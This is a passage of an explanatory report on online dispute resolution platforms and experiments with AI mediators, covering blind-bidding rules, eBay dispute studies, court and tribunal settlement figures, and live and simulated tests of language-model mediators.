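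The *2024/2025 Annual Report* of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal describes a single process that starts with a questionnaire called the Solution Explorer, followed by online negotiation, help from a case manager, and finally a binding decision by a tribunal member. The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022) identified more than 80 US courts that had used an online dispute resolution platform since 2016. In most of these courts, the platform doesn't include a decision stage, and a case that doesn't settle online goes back to a judge.

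The final stage affects the bargaining even when nobody reaches it, because it determines what happens to a party who refuses an offer. A party with no trial to avoid can ignore the platform's emails. Larson and Danser note in *Online Dispute Resolution*, their slides on New York's pilot platform, that the pandemic left courts with no hearing dates to give out, which removed an incentive to use the platform.

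Online dispute resolution platforms provide little direct evidence about language-model mediators, because their software does less than a mediator does. In *AI and Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), Colin Rule, who used to run dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal, writes that the software can currently handle intake, scheduling and documents, and assist negotiation. He lists evaluating cases and negotiating automatically as future uses.

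### A round of blind bidding

Some services do let software set the price. In the simplest form of blind bidding, the parties' secret figures must overlap before the program settles the case. Commercial services in the early 2000s relaxed this requirement, usually by adding a 30% tolerance. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, describe the rule:

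- If the defendant offers at least what the claimant asks, the claimant's figure is the price.
- If the offer is lower, the program adds 30% to it. If the result reaches the claimant's figure, they settle halfway between their original bids.
- Otherwise there is no deal.

The builder will accept no less than $3,000 and the homeowner will pay no more than $5,000, so they should be able to settle easily.

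| Builder asks | Homeowner offers | Offer plus 30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $5,000 | Not needed | Settle at $3,000 |
| $4,600 | $3,800 | $4,940 | Settle at $4,200 |
| $4,600 | $3,600 | $4,680 | Settle at $4,100 |
| $4,600 | $3,500 | $4,550 | No deal |

In the first row, both bid honestly and the builder gets only the minimum, so the builder has a reason to ask for more, with or without the tolerance. The homeowner has a reason to bid low only because of the tolerance. Without it, the homeowner's bid affects whether there is a deal but not the price, so the best plan is to enter the full $5,000 and pay whatever the builder asked. With the tolerance, an offer of $3,600 lowers the price from $4,600 to $4,100. But an offer $100 lower would prevent a deal, although any price between $3,000 and $5,000 would have suited both.

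Gabuthy and Marchand tested the rule on 160 students in Lyon. Each student played 40 rounds as a buyer or a seller, with a new secret limit every round. Without the tolerance, buyers offered about 5% less than their limit on average. With it, they offered 14% less in one version of the game and 27% less in another. The tolerance allowed many deals that would otherwise have failed, but it also discouraged bids that would have overlapped without it. Pairs settled 65.4% of the time without the tolerance and 63.5% with it.

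The effect depended on how much room the pairs had to agree. When nearly all pairs had a deal available that would benefit both sides, the tolerance reduced the settlement rate from 76.5% to 69.2%. When only about 72% had one, the tolerance raised the rate from 54.3% to 57.8%. In every version of the experiment, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pairs with such a deal available failed to settle. In the published paper, Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand (2008) also concluded that the rule makes people bargain less honestly.

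An AI mediator could cause the same problem without any formal rule. If people learn that it tends to propose the midpoint between their opening positions, they will benefit from opening with extreme ones. Blind bidding also handles only one number, so it leaves out other issues, such as the homeowner's leaking shower. After the parties reach a deal, software such as the AI that Yang and Nyarko tested can look for terms that address these issues and are better for both sides.

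### Anger and wording on eBay

The platforms' own figures mostly show how many disputes they handle. *Conflict (and Dispute Resolution) Is a Growth Industry* (Bruns, 2009) reports that eBay had handled some 40 million disputes in the previous year. The figure appears in notes from a conference talk by Ethan Katsh, widely considered the founder of online dispute resolution. It presumably came from eBay, and it doesn't show how many disputes ended in an agreement.

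Researchers learned more from SquareTrade, a company that grew out of a pilot Katsh ran with eBay in 1999. When a trader filed a complaint, SquareTrade emailed the other trader and let the two negotiate on its site. If that failed, the complainant could pay $15 for a human mediator. Once a mediator was involved and the other trader had received the complaint, the two could no longer write to each other through the site.

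*The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) began with 681 disputes in which someone had requested a mediator. It excluded 217 where the parties only wanted to change a rating, 93 where the other trader never responded, and 16 whose outcome was unclear. Of the remaining 355, 42% settled, meaning that both traders clicked to accept the mediator's proposal. The settlement rate falls to about 33% if the 93 disputes without a response are included, though excluding them made sense for a study of how people write to each other.

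The researchers used software to count angry words, such as "hate" and "pissed", in each side's opening comments. Angry complaints tended to get angry replies (a correlation of 0.49), and disputes with angry replies settled less often. The complainant's anger seemed to matter only because of the reply it provoked. Its overall correlation with settlement was −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in settlement. Disputes also settled somewhat more often when the complainant seemed willing to resolve them, for instance by suggesting a solution, but only 4% of complainants did so.

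Anger did no clear harm when the other trader already had a bad reputation. Friedman and colleagues suspected that these traders backed down because they had more to lose, but acknowledged that they may instead have known they were at fault. If they backed down out of fear, they may be less likely to endorse the deal later.

Settlement was also more common when the dispute involved feedback. eBay would remove a negative rating only if a SquareTrade mediator confirmed that both traders had agreed to it. A seller could therefore offer a refund in exchange for a clean record, and the buyer lost almost nothing by agreeing to remove the rating. Both traders gained, but future buyers lost what may have been an accurate warning. Those buyers had no say in the agreement, so even if both traders fully endorsed it, that wouldn't show it was good for everybody.

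In *Sticks and Stones*, Brett, Olekalns and colleagues (2007) studied the wording of 386 eBay disputes. Disputes were more likely to settle when people explained what had caused the problem, and less likely when they expressed negative emotions or gave orders. "The parcel got stuck in customs" should therefore be more likely to lead to a settlement than "Refund me today". The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the person complaining was the buyer or the seller and whether they had received negative feedback.

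Both studies are correlational, and angry people may have worse grievances. Researchers could test this by having an AI mediator soften the wording of a random half of the messages. Friedman and colleagues similarly suggested that human mediators could filter the opening comments before the other side sees them. Both studies measured success only by settlement.

### British Columbia's tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal publishes monthly figures on how its cases end. In one month of 2026, it closed 548 small claims.

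| How the claim ended | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant withdrew it | 232 | 42% |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 190 | 35% |
| Final decision | 104 | 19% |
| Agreement | 22 | 4% |

A default decision usually means the other side never answered, and a non-compliance decision usually means someone stopped following the tribunal's instructions. At least one party therefore did not participate fully in about a third of these claims.

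The 4% probably understates how many people settled, because a builder may withdraw a claim if the customer pays as soon as it arrives. If every withdrawal were a private settlement, 46% of the claims would have ended in agreement. The true share is between 4% and 46%, which is too wide a range to compare with the roughly 50% that settle in small claims mediation.

Agreement was more common when the other side was likely to respond. Of 53 motor vehicle injury claims that closed in the same month, 14 ended by agreement and only one by a default or non-compliance decision. Such claims usually involve an insurance company, which has staff to answer them.

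People used the Civil Resolution Tribunal's Solution Explorer 35,146 times in 2024/2025, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people resolved their disputes themselves. Some surely did, but others may have given up, learned that they had no case or only been curious. To find out, the tribunal would need to contact a sample of these users a few weeks later.

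For those who did file, the average time to resolve a dispute rose from 208 days to 277, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal attributes to more disputes and too few staff. According to its *Participant Survey* (2026), satisfaction in June was still strong in most areas, though the tribunal was trying to improve its speed. Only 41 people responded, while the tribunal closes several hundred disputes a month, most with at least two parties. The survey probably missed people who never responded to the claim against them.

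Parties can turn an agreement into an enforceable order, but the monthly figures stop when a case closes, so they don't show who paid.

### American court platforms

The Markup requested results from about 80 court agencies, and 19 replied. Its reporters also obtained an independent audit of New Mexico's platform and Florida's report on a pilot there.

| Court | Type of case | Settled or resolved on the platform |
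|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Traffic | 411 of 414 (99%) |
| San Joaquin County, California | Traffic | 5,633 of 6,287 (90%) |
| Michigan, statewide | Small claims | 54% of cases in which both sides registered |
| Florida, 9th Circuit | Small claims | 5% |
| New Mexico, statewide | Small claims, including consumer debt | 2.4% of 6,770 |
| Stanislaus County, California | Small claims | 2 of 700 (0.3%) |

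Traffic cases are hardly mediation, because the driver is dealing with a public authority that always responds and probably offers everyone much the same terms. The small claims figures are a better guide to what would happen to the builder and the homeowner.

Participation explains much of the variation in settlement rates. In Florida's 9th Circuit, both sides registered in only 21% of cases, so the 5% that settled were about a quarter of those in which a negotiation was possible. A Michigan official estimated that about 65% of eligible cases never entered the process because the second party didn't register. Often nobody had a correct email address for the defendant, and some plaintiffs had made one up. If 54% of the remaining 35% settled, about 19% of all eligible cases did. The official put the settlement rate for in-person mediation at 70% to 75%, but noted that some people who negotiate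 online might never have made it to an in-person session.

Florida's 18th Circuit referred about 1,800 cases to its online platform in 2021, and roughly 40% settled. New Mexico's auditors called their state's platform "ineffective and inefficient". It cost $150,000 a year and produced about 160 settlements between its launch in 2019 and its suspension in July 2021. If the state paid for two years, each settlement cost nearly $2,000. The court's spokesman replied that many defendants in debt cases had never responded to lawsuits anyway, and that the platform gave them another chance to respond.

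There is even less evidence on satisfaction. Users of a traffic platform in Florida's 11th Circuit were generally pleased, according to the state's report. Resolution Systems Institute summarises a survey of an online programme in which only 53% of parties were satisfied and 23% thought the outcome fair, but just 18 parties responded. None of these figures cover payment after a settlement, which McEwen and Maiman measured in Maine by interviewing the parties.

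A randomised trial would show whether a platform improves on an ordinary court, but such trials have proved hard to run. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings*, tried to run two. They couldn't randomise access to a platform, so they randomised who received extra information about a platform in one trial and who received postcards encouraging its use in the other. The first trial enrolled one person in several months. In the second, the postcards didn't increase use of the platform, but where a platform existed, they did lead more people to deal with their traffic citations, through the platform or otherwise. Danser and colleagues concluded that the supposed benefits of court platforms still lack empirical proof.

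### When silence looks like success

In Utah, small claims defendants had to use the state's platform, and the court could enter a default judgment against those who failed to sign up, meaning the plaintiff won because the defendant didn't respond. The Markup analysed the results and found that default judgments rose in at least one courthouse at the same time as the platform arrived. Payday lenders suing their borrowers benefited most. Many defendants didn't know the platform existed or couldn't work out how to access it.

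Suppose a court with Michigan's participation rate adopted Utah's rule and received 1,000 claims. About 650 defendants would never register and would lose by default. Of the other 350 cases, 189 would settle and 161 would go to a judge. The court could then truthfully report any of these results:

- The platform resolved 84% of claims without a hearing (650 + 189 = 839).
- When both sides took part, 54% of cases settled.
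- Of all claims, 19% ended in an agreement.

Only the last figure shows how often the platform produced an agreement between the parties. The defaults would also make the platform look fast, since a case ends quickly when the defendant doesn't take part. And if the court surveyed only the people who had settled, it would miss those most likely to object. Even if both parties to 80% of the agreements would sign again, only 151 of the 1,000 claims would have led to an endorsed agreement.

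Defaults are also common without a platform, so the fair comparison is between default rates with and without one. In Franklin County, Ohio, which had the first American court platform, 54% of tax cases ended in default before the platform and 44% afterwards. The drop is encouraging, but something else that changed at the same time may have caused it, and the same is true of the rise in Utah.

An AI mediator added to such a platform could help only the people who reach mediation. In the imagined court, raising the settlement rate among those who take part from 54% to 70% would produce 56 more agreements. Getting another 104 defendants to register would produce the same increase without any improvement in the mediation, if they also settled 54% of the time.

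### Why the European Union closed its platform

The European Union had a similar problem on a larger scale. From 2016, a shopper with a complaint about an online purchase could file it on a website run by the European Commission, and online traders had to link to the site. The website forwarded the complaint to the trader but didn't mediate. The shopper and trader then had 30 days to agree on an approved dispute resolution body, and if they didn't, the complaint went no further.

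When the European Commission proposed closing the EU's online dispute resolution platform, it reported that the site had two to three million visits a year, but few visitors filed a complaint and traders responded positively to only 2% of those complaints. About 200 cases a year across the EU reached a dispute resolution body. The Commission judged that this didn't justify the cost. The platform stopped accepting complaints in March 2025 and closed on 20 July.

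The 200 cases probably understate the platform's effect, because some traders presumably settled with the customer directly after receiving the complaint. But traders could choose whether to take part, and an ordinary trader had much less reason to respond than an eBay seller whose reputation was at stake.

### Experiments registered in 2026

Two teams of economists have registered experiments on the bargaining itself. Registering an experiment means publishing its design and main measures, ideally before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

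Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, describes an online experiment in which pairs of people divide 100 points. Each person has a private fallback, a number of points they receive if there is no deal. The planned 3,200 participants were split at random among four procedures:

- **Direct bargaining:** The two exchange offers with no platform.
- **One request each:** Each person states how many points they want. If the requests total 100 or less, the platform splits what is left over equally and recommends the result, which either person can refuse. Requests of 40 and 50 leave 10 points, so the recommendation is 45 and 55.
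- **A second chance:** If the requests total more than 100, each person can revise theirs once.
- **Gap-closing by rule:** If the requests total more than 100, the platform estimates each person's fallback from their request. Suppose they ask for 60 and 55, and the platform estimates fallbacks of 40 and 30. That leaves 30 points to share, so it recommends 55 and 45.

In July, the team added a version for another 600 people with a 50% larger correction, which treats requests as more exaggerated than the estimates suggest. It also reported then that people's requests did not differ significantly with and without the gap-closing rule. In the Lyon experiment, by contrast, buyers bid lower once the software could close the gap. However, the rules differ in several ways, and people in the new experiment can refuse the recommendation. The team has not posted results on agreement rates or earnings,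 or results from an earlier laboratory study, *Experimental investigation of ODR systems* (2023).

That earlier study is about a theoretical limit. When the parties have only one issue to divide, even the best possible rule misses some worthwhile deals and gives them a reason to exaggerate. But when there are two issues that they value differently, a rule can sometimes avoid both problems, because each party can give way on the issue that matters less to them.

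Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026), in *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, ask whether people bargain differently when they can see the other person's gender. They plan to have 240 people negotiate through a fixed algorithm and another 240 exchange offers freely. Half of each group will see simple profile cues about the other person. The researchers will measure how far people's demands exceed their fallbacks, how often they agree, and whether outcomes stay fair when pairs swap fallbacks.

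This design can separate two explanations that were hard to tell apart in Albuquerque, where mediators and opposing parties may both have treated minority claimants differently. A fixed algorithm that uses only the numbers cannot favour men or women directly. If a gap appears only when people can see gender, it must come from what they demand or accept. With 120 people in each condition, the study has a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference but could easily miss a small one. It is due to run until March 2027, and the researchers have not posted results.

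## AI mediators in disputes between two parties

Unlike a fixed bargaining algorithm, a language model can ask a homeowner about a leaking shower, reword a builder's angry message, or suggest a repair in place of part of the price. Early tests only compared the messages that models and people wrote. In 2026, two experiments put a model into live conversations with people who were bargaining. Several companies now offer AI mediation.

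No published study seems to have followed up with two real parties weeks or months after an AI mediator helped them settle to ask whether they would sign the same agreement again. The evidence so far covers only the day of the mediation.

### Early tests of single messages

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on 50 invented disputes, each four messages long. The researchers and six law students chose from 13 ways a mediator could step in, such as suggesting a break, and then wrote the mediator's message. GPT-4o did the same, and evaluators compared the results without knowing which were GPT-4o's.

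The evaluators preferred the model's choice of how to step in in 22 disputes and the humans' choice in 19, and had no preference in 9. This means they thought the model's choice was at least as good as the humans' in 62% of disputes, and the humans' at least as good as the model's in 56%. The model did much better at writing the message itself, where evaluators preferred it in 60% of disputes and the humans in 16%.

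None of the evaluators had mediation experience, and the disputes were invented, so no party could reply. In one dispute, a person wants an embarrassing photo taken off social media. The human mediator told the other person to delete it because keeping it up without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that they both found funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, but the person in the photo might have disagreed.

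Hale, Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025), using recordings of the role-played dispute over a basketball jersey. They reported fuller results in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026). Of 106 online raters, 71 preferred the message from GPT-4, a 2023 model, to one from an untrained person.

The 2026 paper also describes 98 new disputes with an untrained human mediator in the chat. Afterwards, the researchers had GPT-4o mark where it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. This doesn't show that mediating like GPT-4o helps, because calm disputes usually settle anyway and give both the human and the model little reason to step in, so their timing matches.

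### A live mediator in an angry dispute

In September 2026, Hale and Gratch reported a study in which a model mediated the jersey dispute live. The buyer wants a refund, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. People recruited online played the 164 sellers. GPT-4o played every buyer, because many human buyers stay calm and leave little to mediate.

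The AI mediator used two OpenAI models from August 2025. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from 1 to 10, and if the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. The human mediators were 50 online workers given the same short instructions. All the mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which a real mediator would have to find out by asking.

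| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 (47.3%) |
| None | 59 | 32 (54.2%) |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 (58.0%) |

These differences are not statistically significant. The AI's true impasse rate could plausibly be from about 30 percentage points below the novices' rate to 8 points above it. If the true gap is the 11 points seen here, a trial would need about 340 disputes per group to have a good chance of detecting it.

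The AI buyer also seems to have been unusually hard to settle with. When two people role-play this dispute without a mediator, about one in five pairs reach an impasse, compared with more than half in this study. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their results may not apply to disputes between two humans. And because an AI buyer can't endorse an agreement later, even a follow-up call could have measured only one side's view of it.

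The AI seemed to calm the sellers. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotion in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, while the novices' messages had no significant effect. Mediators tend to speak when people are angriest, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. To check this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark when it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly after those moments.

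The emotion scores are rough, though. The measure of negative emotion includes the model's scores for anger, sadness and fear. When the researchers asked people to rate a sample of the messages, the model's anger scores matched those ratings moderately well (a correlation of 0.58), but its sadness and fear scores hardly matched them (0.10 and 0.03).

The study also looked at joint gains. The AI buyer put 57 of its 100 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its bad review of the seller online. The average seller put 39 on refusing a refund and 30 on having that review removed. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer removes the review, they score a combined 87 points on these two issues. If the seller refuses and the review stays up, they score 53.

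The AI's disputes tended to produce more joint points than the novices' when the two sides' priorities differed more, which leaves more room for such trades. This result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). An impasse counted as zero points for both sides, so some of the difference may come from more disputes settling rather than from better deals. A higher total also doesn't mean both sides gained. In the example, the average seller scores 39 points by refusing the refund and only 30 by trading it for the review.

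The clearest difference was that the AI suggested trades at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, while the novices did so at 7%. In one message, the AI proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund or keep it and get a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews in either case. One novice just told both sides that they would have to compromise.

Hale and Gratch think the suggestions may explain the joint gains, though they didn't test this. They also note that an AI mediator that suggests so many solutions is closer to an evaluative mediator than a facilitative one. That could make parties less satisfied later. In Maryland's small civil cases, parties whose human mediators had offered more of their own opinions and solutions were less satisfied with the outcome months afterwards. A trade that reflects what both parties care about may hold up better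 than a mediator's opinion of the case, but nobody followed up with these sellers to check.

The novices are also a weak comparison because someone who has read a few lines of instructions may not think to ask about a return, while a professional mediator probably would.

### Improving a deal after it is made

People often hide what they want until the price is settled. For example, a homeowner in a dispute with a builder might have family arriving in two weeks and no working shower. A builder who knew this could hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on $4,000, the homeowner can safely mention the visit. A third party could then propose that the builder fix the shower this week and the homeowner pay in full the day it is fixed, instead of over three months.

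The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed a procedure in 1985 that he called *post-settlement settlement*. The parties first make their own deal, and a neutral person then looks for one that both prefer. If either party rejects the new deal, the first one stands.

Yang and Nyarko describe an auction experiment that supports Raiffa's reasoning. The suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Only 42% recommended it before the auction, when doing so could drive down the price, but 94% of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards. Some incentive to hide information remains, however. The builder might still exaggerate the cost of the repair to get more in return.

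Yang and Nyarko tested the procedure in January 2026 with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that was several generations old when they published the results that December. The 344 participants worked in pairs, and each pair in the AI group went through four steps:

1. They played the buyer and seller of a web domain, and bargained by chat until they had a deal.
2. GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them privately for three minutes. It had the chat and the deal, but not their confidential role instructions, so it could learn their private aims only if they chose to share them.
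3. The model used both interviews to write a new proposal.
4. Each person saw the old deal and the proposal side by side, and accepted or rejected the proposal. It replaced the old deal only if both accepted.

Pairs in the control group stopped after the first step.

Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs (86.7%). In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. At the end, participants in both groups rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

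| Statement | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The AI group's averages include people who kept their original deal, so they aren't inflated by leaving out people who disliked the proposal.

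The proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Every proposal included terms besides the price, compared with only 12 of the 75 original deals. Seventy proposals covered when and how the buyer would pay, and 65 covered how the seller would transfer the domain.

### Whether acceptance shows that both gained

Yang and Nyarko conclude that the AI routinely found deals that left at least one party better off and neither worse off. A good argument for this is that the parties lost nothing by refusing, and the price almost always stayed the same, so neither side was giving up money for the new terms.

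But acceptance shows only that people expected to be no worse off, and they had other reasons to accept. The AI group was told beforehand that the system would look for "win-win improvements". Participants also knew that their bonus, up to $3, depended on how good the final agreement was, including terms other than the price. Someone with no opinion about a transfer schedule might have accepted it because a longer agreement looked more likely to earn the bonus.

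Because the dispute was a role-play, the parties also never had to carry out their new obligations. A seller who agrees to help move a real web domain may spend an evening on the phone with the buyer. If people come to regret a proposal like this, it will probably be because of the extra promises, which the experiment couldn't test.

The satisfaction ratings may reflect more than the quality of the terms. Nobody interviewed the control group, so being heard may by itself have raised the AI group's ratings, and people may also have liked the terms more because they came from a neutral party. Yang and Nyarko suggest giving every possible term a known value in points, so that researchers can calculate whether both sides gained. This would show whether the deals were better in the role-play, but not whether real parties would still want them later.

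The interviews seem to have filtered out unwanted terms. The AI had instructions to suggest possible terms, and public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews. Only 29 of the 105 people who took a clear position on recognition or promotion wanted it. By comparison, two-thirds of those who took a clear position on the timing of the transfer wanted a term about it.

Earlier post-settlement software had much less success. Yang and Nyarko review a 1997 test by Rangaswamy and Shell in which 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached the post-settlement stage. Six reopened the deal and three improved it. On Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, 163 pairs made an inefficient deal, 52 entered the post-settlement stage, and 21 reached a better deal.

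These programs asked people to put numbers on their priorities before bargaining, then used the numbers to calculate better deals. Some people's priorities had changed by the time they saw the suggestions, but Inspire didn't let them update the numbers. Getting a better deal also meant negotiating with each other again, which some found unpleasant. People using the AI had a short chat and then a yes-or-no choice.

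This probably explains some of the difference, but 87% and 13% (21 of 163) also measure different things. The older studies counted deals that scored higher on the parties' stated priorities, and many pairs never tried to improve their deals. Yang and Nyarko put every pair through the procedure and counted how many accepted.

### Why simulated parties can't endorse an agreement

Live experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models for the parties as well as the mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which was built from 330 real Chinese civil disputes and run more than 14,000 times. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from March 2025, played both the mediator and the parties.

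When the simulated parties had no special instructions, all of them accepted the final solution in 82% of disputes. The researchers then told every party in a dispute to behave in a particular way.

| Instruction to the parties | All accepted | Satisfaction (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 55 |
| Collaborate | 99% | 61 |
| Compromise | 99% | 59 |
| Accommodate the other side | 97% | 53 |
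| Avoid conflict | 37% | 45 |
| Compete | 11% | 35 |

Changing the simulated customers' instructions raised the acceptance rate from 11% to 99%. A company could produce a high settlement rate to advertise just by telling its simulated customers to be cooperative.

Parties told to accommodate the other side nearly always accepted, but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no instructions. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, meaning that the parties agree outwardly but are unhappy with the result. Real people who give in may also be unhappy, though the satisfaction scores are uncertain. Agreement between a model's satisfaction ratings and those of legal experts was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with one another about equally poorly.

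The simulated conversations can still be convincing. Legal experts compared 20 of them with written reconstructions of the same mediations and usually had no preference. But legal experts also wrote the reconstructions, because the real sessions were confidential, so the comparison shows that the model can write what lawyers think a mediation sounds like.

A simulated conversation couldn't show later endorsement, even if it were perfectly realistic. A simulated homeowner doesn't pay the $4,000 or live with the builder's work for the next six months. A researcher could tell the model that six months have passed and ask whether it would sign again, but the answer would be a guess about what people say. Models may also be too willing to settle. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which language models conceded on trades where people would have held out.

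Simulations are better suited to finding obvious failures before real people use a system. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests AI mediators on scenarios built from real conflicts in eight areas of life, varying factors such as how emotional the parties are and how many take part. An automated evaluator scores how much progress the parties make on each topic. Its scores matched those of human experts well (0.82), but the experts were also judging the conversation from outside.

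### Services that people can use now

AI-driven mediation is not yet the norm, according to *AI Mediation* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, but several companies offer it. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) lists Bot Mediation, Immediation and New Era ADR among online dispute resolution companies, and says people have been slow to adopt such services. Resolution.inc seems to be the newest entrant. It opened on December 4 to businesses, their customers, and AI agents acting for them, according to Plentisoft's *Resolution.inc Announces Launch of AI-Powered Dispute Resolution Platform* (2026).

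The AI mediator described in the most detail is Adri, from Dyspute.ai. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, the company's founder, Renee Jackson, says it is for disputes too small to justify a human mediator's fee, such as a landlord keeping a tenant's deposit. Adri runs on two language models, which Jackson doesn't name in the interview. It talks with each party privately, then immediately proposes a settlement. The parties vote on it, give private feedback, and can make counteroffers or vote on revised proposals whenever they like.

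Each party can see how the other voted, which may discourage honest voting. Suppose Adri proposes $4,000 and the builder votes yes. The homeowner now knows the builder would take $4,000, and can vote no and offer $3,700. A builder who expects this may reject an acceptable figure. Human mediators usually avoid the problem by keeping the votes secret, so a party who votes no never finds out whether the other voted yes.

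Proposing a figure so early could also fix the parties' attention on it. One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed had a case in which talks stalled around a settlement figure after an AI suggested it.

Adri does not predict who would win in court. Jackson says mediators have asked for such predictions, but is reluctant to add them because language models tend to overstate the strength of anyone's case. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports a similar complaint from lawyers, that clients who consult AI themselves come to expect too much, which makes their cases harder to settle.

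This could easily cause an impasse between the builder and the homeowner. The builder originally saw a 70% chance of winning the $6,000, while the homeowner put the builder's chance at 60%. If one chatbot persuades the builder that the chance is 90%, the least the builder will accept rises from $3,000 to $4,200. If another persuades the homeowner that it is only 40%, the most the homeowner will pay falls from $5,000 to $3,800, and no amount is acceptable to both. An AI mediator could help by giving both the same assessment, provided it was accurate.

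There is a little evidence that a language model can at least predict a settlement. Greig (2025), a commercial mediator, describes an experiment inspired by the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements for groups, in *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* Greig gave a model the papers from 12 past disputes and asked it to estimate the likely outcomes of a trial and suggest a settlement figure. Every figure was within 10% of the actual settlement.

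Greig refined the instructions carefully before getting this result and doesn't report testing them on new disputes, so they may have suited these 12 cases unusually well. A model that accurately predicts past settlements could also be predicting figures that the parties weren't glad to have accepted, for example if they settled because they were exhausted.

Greig doubted that people would trust such a figure anyway. After a long day of mediation, a party can believe that the last offer is the best one available, but a number that arrives in a minute doesn't give them that reassurance. Greig's own experimental service therefore shows people a summary and then a fuller analysis before it suggests a figure. This might give them good reasons to trust the figure, or only make them more likely to accept it.

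### What mediators and users want

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators. Sixteen were interested in an AI that supported a session without taking it over, and ten were interested in help with notes and questions during the session. Eight wanted the AI to draft agreements, a task that one said could take seven hours in a complicated divorce.

The mediators disagreed about how much an AI should say. One divorce mediator felt unable to tell people that they were overestimating their chances in court, and wanted an AI to do it. This mediator also imagined one day supervising sessions run by AI and stepping in only when something went wrong. Another was happy for an AI to suggest options as long as the parties made the decision.

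The people who set up the AI also have to decide what it should aim for. One divorce mediator described clients fleeing an abusive marriage who knowingly gave up money they could have won in court, because settling would get them out sooner. Someone who has weighed that choice carefully may be more likely than most to stand by the agreement a year later. But an AI that assessed only the terms might rate it a bad deal, and one designed to stop mediation at any sign of abuse would block it.

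Users also seem to want a person involved. The first version of Adri, launched in March 2025, worked without a human, and many of its testers said they would be more comfortable with one. Dyspute.ai rebuilt it and, since January 2026, has sold it to mediators and mediation organisations, who can step in when a case stalls. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, some people hoped AI mediation would be cheap, fast or neutral, and some thought it a good idea only with a human involved.

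The human supervising an Adri case can see everything, including the private conversations and each party's feedback on the proposals. This is reasonable, since the supervisor is a mediator too, but people who think they are confiding only in a program should know about it. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students tried an AI mediator in a scripted disagreement. They liked that it seemed neutral and softened the argument. They also wanted a say in how it turned their private thoughts into something the team would see.

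### Following up real parties

*SpeakSoftly* (2026) comes closest to a study of real disputes over time. In it, couples who were trying to argue better, rather than settle a claim, used an AI that suggested gentler wording during their own arguments at home. The study lasted four weeks, but the couples filled in each questionnaire on the day of the argument. The researchers analysed only couples who used the program in three arguments, once in each of its three modes, so the results exclude anyone who gave up early.

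*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* tested an AI that prepares people for mediation, but the study did not include the mediation itself. The planned next step is to run the AI for all the parties to a dispute and study how its reports help a human mediator in the joint session.

Dyspute.ai is better placed to find out what happens to real agreements. Jackson hoped to have a meaningful amount of data from its pilots by autumn 2026, but no results seem to have been public by early December. The mediator's screen already shows whether the parties have signed. Six months after they sign, the company could ask both parties whether the other side had done what it promised and whether they would sign again.

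## AI mediators in group deliberation

Far more people have taken part in tests of AI mediation for groups than for two-party disputes, but the groups discussed public questions, and participants gave up nothing by accepting the result. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

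The researchers call the system a mediator because it deals with each person privately, as in a caucus, though drafting statements for a group is closer to facilitation. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the researchers' reading, he held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

### How the machine drafts a statement

Suppose five residents of the builder's town discuss whether to allow building work on Sundays. The process takes about 15 minutes:

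1. Each resident privately writes a short opinion.
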